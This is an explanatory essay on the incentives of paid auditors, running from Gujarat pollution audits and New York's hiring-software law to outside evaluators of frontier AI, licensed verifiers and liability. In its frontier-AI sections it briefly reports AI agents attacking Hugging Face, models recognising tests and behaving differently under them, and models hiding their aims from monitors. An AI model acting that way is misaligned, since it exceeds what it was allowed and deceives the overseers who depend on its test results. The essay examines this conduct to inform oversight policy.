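In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, introduced yearly environmental audits for highly polluting plants. An audit firm visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the state's pollution board. The rules were strict on paper. The board could decertify an auditor for false reports, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a plant that filed nothing risked losing its water and electricity.

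But the plant hired and paid the auditor. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the visits and laboratory tests for a typical textile mill cost about 40,000. Auditors and plants both said plants could buy a report for as little as 10,000. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the samples they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the board to test a different arrangement on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They put 233 plants, chosen at random, on a new system for two years and left the other 240 on the old one. The new system changed four things:

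- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a common pool, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to re-measure a random 20 per cent of the readings, typically ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the re-checks earned 52,500 rupees an audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000.

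Late in the second year, the engineers also re-checked some plants on the old system, and those plants' auditors did not expect the checks. In the table, "just under the limit" means between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the limit, according to re-checks | 56% | 62% |
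| False passes (the difference) | 29% | 5% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just under the limit, according to re-checks | 19% | 14% |

The new system cut false passes by about 80 per cent. Under the old one, auditors had mostly invented dust readings just below the limit, which presumably attracted less attention than very clean ones. Inventing readings was evasion because it broke the scheme's rules, but a plant that only shopped around for a lenient auditor broke none.

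Audit firms that worked under both systems at once were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new one. The reform therefore worked at least partly by changing firms' incentives, not just by attracting more honest auditors. The common pool removed the reward for leniency, much as the FCC's cuts to call fees had removed the reward for attracting calls.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that they helped, but every auditor in the new system got them at the same time, so other changes that year could have contributed. Some of the changes would probably fail alone. A higher fee without re-checks, for example, would let an auditor keep the extra money or pass some of it back to the client.

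### Did the plants get cleaner?

About six months after the last audits, engineers measured pollution at the plants again. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28 per cent cut. Nearly all of the reduction was in waste water. A few very dirty plants on the old system account for part of the difference, and capping the most extreme readings shrinks it to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

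The share of readings within the legal limits rose only from 57 to 60 per cent, which could be due to chance. This is because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. For one common measure of water pollution, the limit was 30 milligrams a litre, but the average on re-checking was 191 at plants that discharged their waste water directly, so a plant at that level could halve its pollution and still be breaking the law.

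The plants' behaviour makes sense given how the board punished them. When its own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the electricity in under 10 per cent of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70 per cent, so a plant slightly over the limit risked little from an honest report. Accurate auditing therefore improved performance only where the regulator was willing to act on bad results.

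Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 a plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they call these numbers far from definitive. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the re-checkers began to collude with auditors. 3ie (2019), which funded part of the research, reports that the board approved random assignment, fixed fees and re-checks in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the plants nor officials can choose them. According to Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025), India's new national rules also assign auditors at random.

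The same problem may arise outside Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues cite a study by Strobl and Xia that compared credit ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency had more business at stake, as one would expect if clients' money influenced the ratings. But a well-known auditor has a reputation to lose, and even in Gujarat there was some evidence that auditors known for accuracy could charge more. Random assignment is also harder where an auditor needs months to learn a client's business, and Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments there.

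The reform did not address plants that avoided audits altogether. Under both systems, about three plants in ten filed no audit each year, usually claiming that the scheme did not cover them. The dirtiest plants seem to have been the most likely not to file.

### New York's hiring law

That gap nearly made a law on AI ineffective. Under Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, New York City employers may not use certain hiring software unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). Employers must also publish the results and tell applicants about the software.

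The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it advances 50 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women, the ratio is 0.72. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. But the city's law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish 0.72 and keep using the software, subject to ordinary discrimination laws.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required documents at 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. The students found 18 audits and 13 notices to applicants.

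Each employer decides for itself whether the law applies, so those numbers do not mean that 95 per cent of employers broke it. The law covers software that "substantially" assists a hiring decision. The city reads this to mean that the employer relies on the software's score alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other factors. An employer that gives the score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 35 and experience 25 therefore needs an audit. Another employer that uses the same software but gives the score 35 per cent and the interview 40 does not need one, so long as the score never overrules the other factors. Applicants may notice no difference.

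An employer with no published audit might therefore have no such software, have decided that its software is out of scope, or have audited it and kept the results private. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance," in which an outsider can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many don't.

Staying out of scope is also cheaper. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day for a single violation, and the law gave the city no power to look for violations. A discrimination lawsuit can cost much more, and a published audit with a bad ratio would help the plaintiffs. In the profit condition, *g* is the legal risk avoided and *c* may be no more than the cost of a memo about how recruiters weigh the scores. Nearly all the published audits showed ratios above 0.8. The software may have been fair, but employers with worse results also had good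 reason not to publish them.

Published audits became more common. In September 2023, *NYC AI Audit Law* (Fleischer-Black) identified five companies with public results, and *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) later found 116 audits to study. Some employers avoided the software altogether, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). This may not have helped applicants, since nobody has to publish an audit of human recruiters.

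In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, an IT company's summary, reports that the city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, where the Comptroller's staff found 17. It also reports that the agency had received two complaints in two years, and that only three of twelve test calls about the law reached the right office. The low number of complaints doesn't show that employers were complying, because rejected applicants rarely know what software scored their applications. The agency has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement,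 NYC Promises Improvements*.

This evidence is weaker than Gujarat's, because there was no comparison group and nobody measured whether hiring became fairer. But it does show that a law can create a market for audits that reveals little if the companies decide which of them need one.

### Two tasks, one reward

The usual economic explanation for effort going into passing audits comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). The paper addresses, among other things, why employers often pay fixed wages even when they can measure output well and workers respond strongly to bonuses. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that most jobs include several tasks, some of which are hard to measure. A teacher paid by pupils' test scores will spend less time on whatever the test leaves out.

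In the simplest version, a worker has two equally tiring tasks, and the employer can measure only one. The worker is willing to put in a full day for a fixed wage and does not mind how the day is divided, so the employer can ask for a sensible mix. If the employer adds even a small bonus for the measured task, each hour moved to that task earns the worker more money for no extra effort, so the worker spends the whole day on it. An employer that needs both tasks done does better without the bonus.

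An AI developer is in a similar position if customers or regulators reward a test score and cannot see safety directly. The numbers in the following example are invented. A developer has 100 units of effort to divide between making a model safer and preparing it for a published test. With *s* units of safety work and *p* units of preparation, it scores

4√*s* + 8√*p*

on the published test. The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. Preparation pays twice as well as safety work on this test but adds nothing on a surprise test, where the model scores only 4√*s*. Each point is worth $1 million in sales.

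Without surprise tests, the developer does best when the last unit of each kind of effort adds the same number of points. This happens when *p* is four times *s*, so the developer puts 20 units into safety and 80 into preparation.

If a regulator runs a surprise test with probability *q*, replaces the published score with the new one, and fines the developer *f* million dollars for each point of difference, a point gained by preparation is worth 1 − *q*(1 + *f*) million dollars on average. The table sets *q* at 20 per cent, the chance of a re-check in Gujarat.

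| Re-checks | Safety | Preparation | Published test | Surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 80 | 89 | 18 |
| 20% chance, no fine | 28 | 72 | 89 | 21 |
| 20% chance, $1.5 million a point | 50 | 50 | 85 | 28 |
| 20% chance, $4 million a point | 100 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Re-checks have little effect unless they carry a fine. Without a fine, the regulator would have to re-check half the time to get an even split. In Gujarat, the auditors had something to lose even before the bonus began, because the board could decertify them.

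The published score is nearly useless here. It barely changes while the surprise score rises by more than half, and the developer that puts everything into safety has the worst published score of the four, so a customer who compared developers by that score would choose the wrong one.

The example assumes that the surprise test measures safety itself. Gujarat's engineers could sample the same chimney with the same equipment as the auditor, but testers of frontier models have no comparable instrument for measuring safety. Preparation is also rarely a complete waste, since training a model to refuse the dangerous requests on a published test may teach it to refuse others. If preparation also helped on the surprise test, the developer's original split would be less harmful than it looks.

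Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy would be to weaken the reward for the measured task. If the score earned no reward, the developer would not prepare for the test, but it would do only as much safety work as its customers demanded or it thought necessary. That could be a lot or very little, which is why governments consider mandatory testing.

### Companies that sell compliance

Software security certification is the closest existing industry to a market for AI audits. Before a large company buys software, it often asks the seller for a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm gives its opinion on how the seller protects data. No general law requires the report, but a start-up that wants large customers may have to get one. *Scytale is talking about what's actually killing deals* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Scytale, which sells compliance help, sent an LED truck around New York's technology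 week to warn start-ups that they would lose customers without SOC 2, a pitch more about winning sales than keeping out hackers.

Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* estimates that Vanta, the leading seller of compliance software, had yearly revenue of about $220 million at its 2025 funding round, and that its rival Drata had $98 million in January 2025. Much of what these companies sell is useful. Their software collects evidence that staff would otherwise gather by hand, which reduces ordinary compliance costs, and it can warn a client when a safeguard stops working.

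The incentives are more awkward when the same company helps a client prepare for an audit and also judges the result. Thoropass sells compliance software and audits its clients through its own accounting firm. According to YesPress' *Thoropass*, a promotional profile, clients report finishing up to 60 per cent faster than by the traditional route. Other accountants review the firm's work, and speed is not evidence of leniency. But a company that advertises an easy audit has a reason not to fail its customers, and neither the buyer of the software nor the public chooses the auditor.

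In March 2026 an anonymous writer who claimed to work at a former client accused Delve, a start-up that had been valued at $300 million, of selling false assurance. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the writer alleged that Delve produced identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of security measures and used unaccredited overseas firms for certification. Sacra puts the alleged number of nearly identical reports at 493.

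Delve denied the accusations. It called the post "misleading" and said it contained inaccurate claims, The American Bazaar reported, and it attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. It later removed some audit firms from its network and offered customers free re-audits, and its co-founder Karun Kaushik admitted that the company "grew too fast and fell short" of its own standards, according to a summary of TechCrunch's reporting by UDLAP, a Mexican university. The start-up investor Y Combinator dropped the company, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). Kaushik's admission did not concede fraud, and the central allegations remain unproven.

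The allegations came out when a dissatisfied client, not a regulator or a re-checker, compared reports that customers had been relying on. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that companies that relied on flawed certificates may bear the legal risk, which gives buyers some reason to look harder next time. Several clients moved to rivals, and Sacra thinks the affair is helping established sellers such as Vanta, so reputation does discipline this market, though only after a leak.

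RISCPoint's *The SOC 2 Industry Is Facing an Arthur Andersen Moment* (2026) compares the whole industry to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that collapsed after the Enron scandal. RISCPoint works in the same industry and would gain if customers came to distrust cheaper competitors, and accusations against one company are weak evidence about the rest.

Most compliance software would probably pass the survival test, because a stricter standard would give clients more evidence to collect, but a seller that gave every client the same report would fail. Regulators could look for such sellers by comparing prices with costs. In Gujarat, an audit priced below the cost of its laboratory tests was a sign that nobody had done the tests, and officials could have noticed this without re-measuring any chimneys. The same check may soon be useful for AI, since Sacra expects AI governance to be Vanta's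 next big market.

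## Outside testing of frontier AI models

The main outside evaluators of frontier AI models do not depend on fees from the companies they test, which was the most obvious problem with the Gujarat auditors. METR, a nonprofit that studies how capable and how dangerous AI models are, relies mainly on donations. Transluce, another nonprofit, is taking no payment for the work it starts at OpenAI in December 2026. But developers still choose their evaluators, decide what the evaluators may see and have a say in what they publish.

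### Who pays, who chooses and who can stop publication

Until recently, evaluators usually received a nearly finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, thinks this is too late. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may come from models that a company uses internally long before release, and that many risks depend on how well the company monitors its models. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Apollo argues that no test of a finished model could have caught that problem, which arose much earlier in development.

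In September Dario Amodei promised evaluators such as METR "employee-like access" to Anthropic, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compares Altman's promise with what OpenAI later offered.

Anthropic gave six METR staff this kind of access in October. According to its announcement, *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

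OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names four assessors with separate jobs:

- Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to examine whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards.
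- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar faults.
- Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers and publish some of what it learns.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks that all four are good choices but that Goodfire's job looks like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests some independence, though Goodfire may still have a reason to stay on good terms with a potential buyer.

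The UK AI Security Institute is part of the British government, so no developer can dismiss it. But British law does not require developers to hand over unreleased models, so the Institute needs their consent for early access, and it cannot block a release. It is not always clear what a developer gets in return. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers usually grant access to non-public information through individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

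| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI | UK AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Mainly METR's donors | Transluce, with OpenAI covering computing and equipment | British taxpayers |
| Who chooses | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also approves each person | The government, with the developer's consent for early access |
| What the developer can keep out of print | Confidential details, by narrow redactions | Confidential details, and all results on models that only OpenAI uses | Depends on contracts that are mostly private |

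Transluce is unusually open about the terms of its access to OpenAI. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that this access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

The ban on publishing results about internal models matters most, because Apollo expects some of the worst risks to come from internal use. Transluce will examine at least one such model but cannot tell the public anything about it. The complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people with authority will read them, but only within the organisation that Transluce is assessing.

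Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's four assessors seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what it learns from such conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it some other way, although it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. These rules would give an employee who knew about a hidden problem good reason to keep quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

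Anthropic's arrangement has critics too. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to recuse itself under the independence rules for accountants. He adds that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has.

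The complaint about social ties is fair, but METR's published reviews of Anthropic have been quite harsh. The objection about authority is stronger, because Anthropic could end METR's access tomorrow and suffer only some embarrassment, while a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if its findings have little influence on a developer's decisions.

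### Three reviews that agreed

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports at least three times in 2026. Each time, it agreed that the risk was low but found something important wrong.

In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The evidence included a survey of people who used the model. METR objected that the sample was too small, that the questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in Anthropic's report alone.

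The October review covered misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause it. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

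The structure of Anthropic's argument helps to explain the complaint. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) concludes that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is "very unlikely", based on four arguments, two of which say that it is "unlikely" and two only that it is "somewhat unlikely". Weak arguments can legitimately be combined into a strong one if they are independent. If each cut the odds of hidden misalignment to a third, four independent arguments would cut them to one eighty-first. But if a model that was good at hiding its aims could get past all four, the four together would still cut the odds only to about a third. Anthropic lists as a limitation that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which would weaken several of the arguments at once.

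In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

A law that protected any developer whose reviewer agreed that the risk was low would have protected Anthropic all three times. In May it would have done so because of evidence that was not in Anthropic's report, and in October because the models were too weak to be very dangerous. The October reason no longer applies once the developer trains a stronger model. A reviewer can therefore be right that the current risk is low and still find problems with the developer's methods. A rule that recorded only whether the developer passed would leave those problems out.

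Judging a possible law by these reviews may be a little unfair, since METR wrote them to inform readers and a licensed verifier would have to apply a standard. Under a standard that covered the quality of the evidence, METR might well have failed Anthropic's February report.

### Seeing more and publishing less

For the October review, METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and its feedback led to small changes in wording and method. For the November work, METR had extensive non-public data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published with the review, opens by saying that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

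Anthropic said the redactions were meant to protect information that could speed up other developers. This is a reasonable concern, since the subject was how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, and faster rivals would make the race more dangerous. But METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the points where another expert might have judged differently.

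Reports on outside testing do not always need heavy redaction. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text. But the more an evaluator sees, the more of its evidence will be secret, so deeper access does not automatically give the public better information.

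In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that publishing the evidence is more urgent than verification. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, thinks the companies' safety claims are too vague for anyone to verify. If evaluators normally explain what they saw and how they analysed it, outside scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and a company will find it harder to hire a friendly one. Other experts could then re-check an evaluator's work, as the engineers did in Gujarat, but only where the developer allows the evidence to be released.

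### Levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* describes a more demanding system. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, with deep access to non-public information. They want auditors to examine the whole company, including its internal use of models, its security and how it makes decisions, because a model that looks safe in isolation can still do harm in a badly run company.

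Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, which describe how much confidence a reader should place in an audit. At the first, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. At the second, which they recommend the leading developers adopt soon, auditors have more access, rely less on the company's word and look at risks across the company. The third and fourth are not yet feasible. Only at the fourth could auditors rule out that the company had deceived them about something important.

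Other recommendations address the incentives that spoiled the Gujarat audits. Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and people would have to wait before moving between a developer and its auditor. Standard contract terms would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor. An "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal, would inspect auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Brundage and colleagues also call for urgent research into ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. An audit's conclusions would lapse when the facts behind them changed, which would have dealt with the October review's reliance on weak models.

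Several of the paper's many authors work for METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would gain influence if governments required audits. This is a reason to treat its recommendation to require audits in public procurement with some caution, but the paper openly acknowledges how little today's audits can establish.

The paper also recommends "targeted safe harbours" for people who do good-faith safety research and auditing, provided that auditors follow best practice. Brundage and colleagues say that this protection should avoid leaving a gap in liability. The term "safe harbour" can also mean protecting a developer from claims by people its model has harmed. If a law gave that protection for a first-level audit, a developer could escape liability by passing a review that relied largely on its own account of itself.

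### Licensed verifiers

In 2025, California considered SB 813, a bill by state senator Jerry McNerney under which the attorney general would have licensed private bodies to certify AI models. A developer with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill stalled in the state Senate that year. SB 53, which California did pass, offers no such protection.

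Developers could shop for lenient verifiers under a scheme like SB 813. Suppose a developer faces a 1 per cent chance each year of a $1 billion judgment, and a certificate would defeat half of such claims. The certificate is then worth $5 million a year. If a thorough verifier charges $2 million and passes 60 per cent of its clients, while a lenient one charges $1 million and passes everyone, the developer has a financial reason to choose the lenient one.

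| | Thorough verifier | Lenient verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of the certificate | $3 million | $5 million |
| Fee | $2 million | $1 million |
| Expected gain | $1 million | $4 million |

The figures are invented, but developers would choose the lenient verifier with almost any numbers, because every verifier's certificate gives the same protection. The attorney general could withdraw the lenient verifier's licence, but would probably not discover the leniency until after an accident.

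Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, make a more ambitious proposal in *Regulatory Markets* (2026). They argue that legislatures and agencies are too slow and lack the expertise to write technical rules for AI. Industry bodies have the expertise, but nobody elected them to decide, for example, how much risk is worth taking for faster innovation.

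In Hadfield and Clark's scheme, a government sets the outcomes it wants, such as a low rate of fraudulent payments or hiring without unjustified discrimination. It licenses private regulators that can show they achieve those outcomes, and every company covered must hire one. The private regulators write detailed rules, monitor their clients and penalise violations. Hadfield and Clark expect competition for clients to make the regulators invest in better methods, such as software that constantly samples a bank's transactions. Governments would audit the regulators and could recognise each other's licences, so a regulator could work in many countries.

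Hadfield and Clark's proposal to let AI companies choose among private regulators is a serious answer to the shortage of government expertise, though they do not claim that it suits every case. The choice also gives companies an incentive to shop for a lenient regulator. To guard against this, the government would audit each private regulator against the outcomes, so how well the safeguard works depends on how often the bad outcome happens.

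If a strict regulator's clients handle a million payments a year with one fraud per thousand, and a lenient regulator's clients handle as many with twice the fraud rate, the government will see 1,000 frauds in one case and 2,000 in the other. It can identify the lenient regulator within a year. If each regulator instead has ten clients whose yearly risk of causing a catastrophe is one in a thousand under the strict regulator and two in a thousand under the lenient one, the strict regulator should see a catastrophe about once a century and the lenient one about once every fifty years. The government would learn nothing useful from outcomes in time to act.

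For rare disasters, a government would therefore have to judge private regulators by something else, most likely test results. But Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports, from Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, that models can behave differently when they recognise a test. A law that made a test score its standard could therefore certify models that behave well only during the test. Regulatory markets look promising for frequent, countable harms but much weaker for the catastrophes that frontier AI rules mostly aim to prevent.

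### Removing the reward for leniency

The most successful remedy in Gujarat combined random assignment, payment from a common pool and re-checks. Random assignment does not suit frontier AI well because there are only a handful of capable evaluators, and METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. Evaluators specialise, so Goodfire could not simply replace Apollo. Developers also have a legitimate interest in screening anyone who will see their secrets.

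None of these obstacles rules out random assignment. A government could vet a list of evaluators in advance and assign them to developers at random for terms of several years. Even with only three on the list, a developer could not reward a lenient one with its business. Random assignment is harder to reconcile with regulatory markets, because Hadfield and Clark rely on competition for clients to produce better methods, which it would end. Private regulators could compete instead for licences or for accuracy bonuses from a common pool, but a government would then have to decide which of them was accurate, and that is part of the work the scheme was meant to spare it.

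A government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute could judge a verifier's work by repeating a random fifth of its tests, with unannounced variations, and comparing the results. The two-task model suggests that this would do little unless somebody lost money or a licence over a large discrepancy. The Institute would also need a right of access that it does not have now. Repeating a test of whether a model helps with a cyberattack takes a few days, but repeating a four-month investigation of how a company trains its models would take much longer.

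The third remedy is to keep developers liable for harm even after their models pass an outside test. Suppose a safety improvement would cost $30 million and reduce the yearly chance of $2 billion in harm from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. A developer that must pay for the harm saves $40 million on average, so it makes the improvement. If a certificate halves the chance that victims can recover their losses, the developer saves only $20 million and does not make it. This can happen even when the verifier is honest, if its standard does not require the improvement.

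A court could still treat a review as evidence that the developer took care. A thorough review would help the developer more than a shallow one, which gives it a reason to choose a strict evaluator. This is a much better incentive than a certificate that is worth the same however strict the review was. The incentive stops growing once the possible harm exceeds everything the developer owns, because the developer cannot pay more than that. Insurance could raise this limit somewhat, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to settle quickly whether insurers may exclude AI risks from their policies.

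Continued liability requires the least government work of the three, since courts already exist and no agency has to identify lenient verifiers. Random assignment and re-checks are more useful against disasters too large for a lawsuit to put right.

### If compliance becomes cheap

All of these schemes cost money, and smaller developers would find them harder to afford. In *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (Institute for Law and AI, 2026), O'Keefe and Frazier argue that AI will itself cut much of the cost. Future systems could run tests on a model, compile the required reports, watch for incidents and notify regulators. They agree on this although O'Keefe generally leans towards regulation and Frazier against it.

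O'Keefe and Frazier cite an official estimate that companies would spend about $55 billion on initial compliance with California's privacy law, and a study finding that the average firm spends 1.34 per cent of its labour costs on regulatory tasks. They suggest that legislators who fear regulating too early could pass a rule with an "automatability trigger", so that it takes effect only once AI has brought the cost of compliance below a set level. This would also reduce the advantage large companies have because they can afford lawyers.

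The trigger has a weakness if companies supply the cost estimates, since a company that wants to postpone the rule will report high costs. An agency could avoid this by having independent testers run the software on sample cases. O'Keefe and Frazier distinguish administrative costs, such as paperwork, from the substantive cost of changing a product, and they expect more of the total to remain after automation than some other writers do.

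That distinction helps to answer whether AI that makes compliance cheaper also makes it cheaper to find ways around the rules. AI that drafts a safety report can also draft a memo on why the company does not need one, and compare a hundred ways of structuring a product to find the one with the lightest duties. In the profit condition, automation reduces *c*, the cost of exploiting a gap. But it also reduces *g*, because avoiding paperwork saves a company less when the paperwork is cheap.

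Suppose avoiding a rule costs $2.2 million in legal and administrative work, and AI cuts the cost of all such work by 90 per cent. The table uses invented figures to show the result for two rules.

| | Paperwork | Real safety work | Gain from avoidance now | Gain after automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule A | $1 million | None | –$1.2 million | –$0.12 million |
| Rule B | $1 million | $1 million | –$0.2 million | $0.88 million |

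Nobody avoids either rule today. After automation, avoiding Rule A still costs more than complying with it, but avoiding Rule B costs less, because legal work becomes cheaper while the safety work costs as much as before. Automation therefore makes avoidance more attractive mainly for rules that require companies to change something, which are the rules most worth having.

Regulators can use the same tools, and O'Keefe and Frazier say that automated compliance works best when oversight is also automated responsibly. Software could compare every filing and flag companies that used the same loophole, much as customers comparing Delve's reports noticed the alleged similarities. But closing a loophole usually takes a new rule, and the FCC needed years to do that even when the problem was widely known. There is no evidence yet on whether companies or regulators will gain more from these tools.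 A law can help regulators by using broad definitions and letting an agency designate a company that falls just outside them, as the European Commission can with AI models.

### How strict a minimum should be

Better verification would not determine how high to set the standard. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* offers one answer, based on a mathematical model. In the model, an AI provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then bargains over its fee with each business that builds products on its AI. Those businesses can add their own safety work before they compete for customers.

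The provider tends to spend too little on improvements, even if the only goal is to maximize the industry's total profits. Suppose an improvement costs the provider $1 million and is worth $300,000 to each of five businesses, for a total of $1.5 million. If the provider can capture only 40 per cent of that through higher fees, it receives $600,000, so it does not make the improvement. Together, the five businesses would be willing to pay more, but each negotiates alone. A rule requiring the improvement would leave the industry as a whole $500,000 better off.

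The next improvement might also cost $1 million but be worth only $100,000 to each business. Requiring it too would leave the industry $500,000 worse off. In the model, strict rules never reduce spending on safety, but they can cut profits enough that businesses stop using AI or the provider leaves the market. In the earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, a weak rule could lower safety. The newer paper attributes that result to the earlier model's simpler assumptions about costs and its lack of competition among the businesses that buy the AI.

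The economic model covers everyday mistakes, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, but not catastrophic risks. It assumes that accidents become rarer in a predictable way as companies collect more safety data. Its main measure of welfare does not count harm to customers, which probably makes strict rules look worse than they are.

The model also assumes perfect enforcement, with an audit that measures safety correctly and fines large enough to deter violations, which rules out arbitrage. If the audit were a published test instead, developers would put part of their extra spending into preparing for the test, and a higher minimum would improve safety less than the model predicts.

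In the same model, raising the fines for accidents also increases safety spending. This reduces profits too, but nobody has to measure safety in advance, because a court or an agency can count the accidents after they happen. That is a good argument for relying more on penalties and less on certificates for everyday errors, which are frequent enough to count.

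## Orders to share data and systems with rivals

No AI safety law now in force requires developers to share their technology with competitors. Competition law has come closer in two cases against Google, one American and one European. In both, officials have had to decide what a dominant company must share, with whom, at what price and for how long, much as the FCC did in 1996. The cases concern competition in search and AI assistants rather than AI safety, so they are mainly evidence of how regulators now design sharing duties.

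### The American search case

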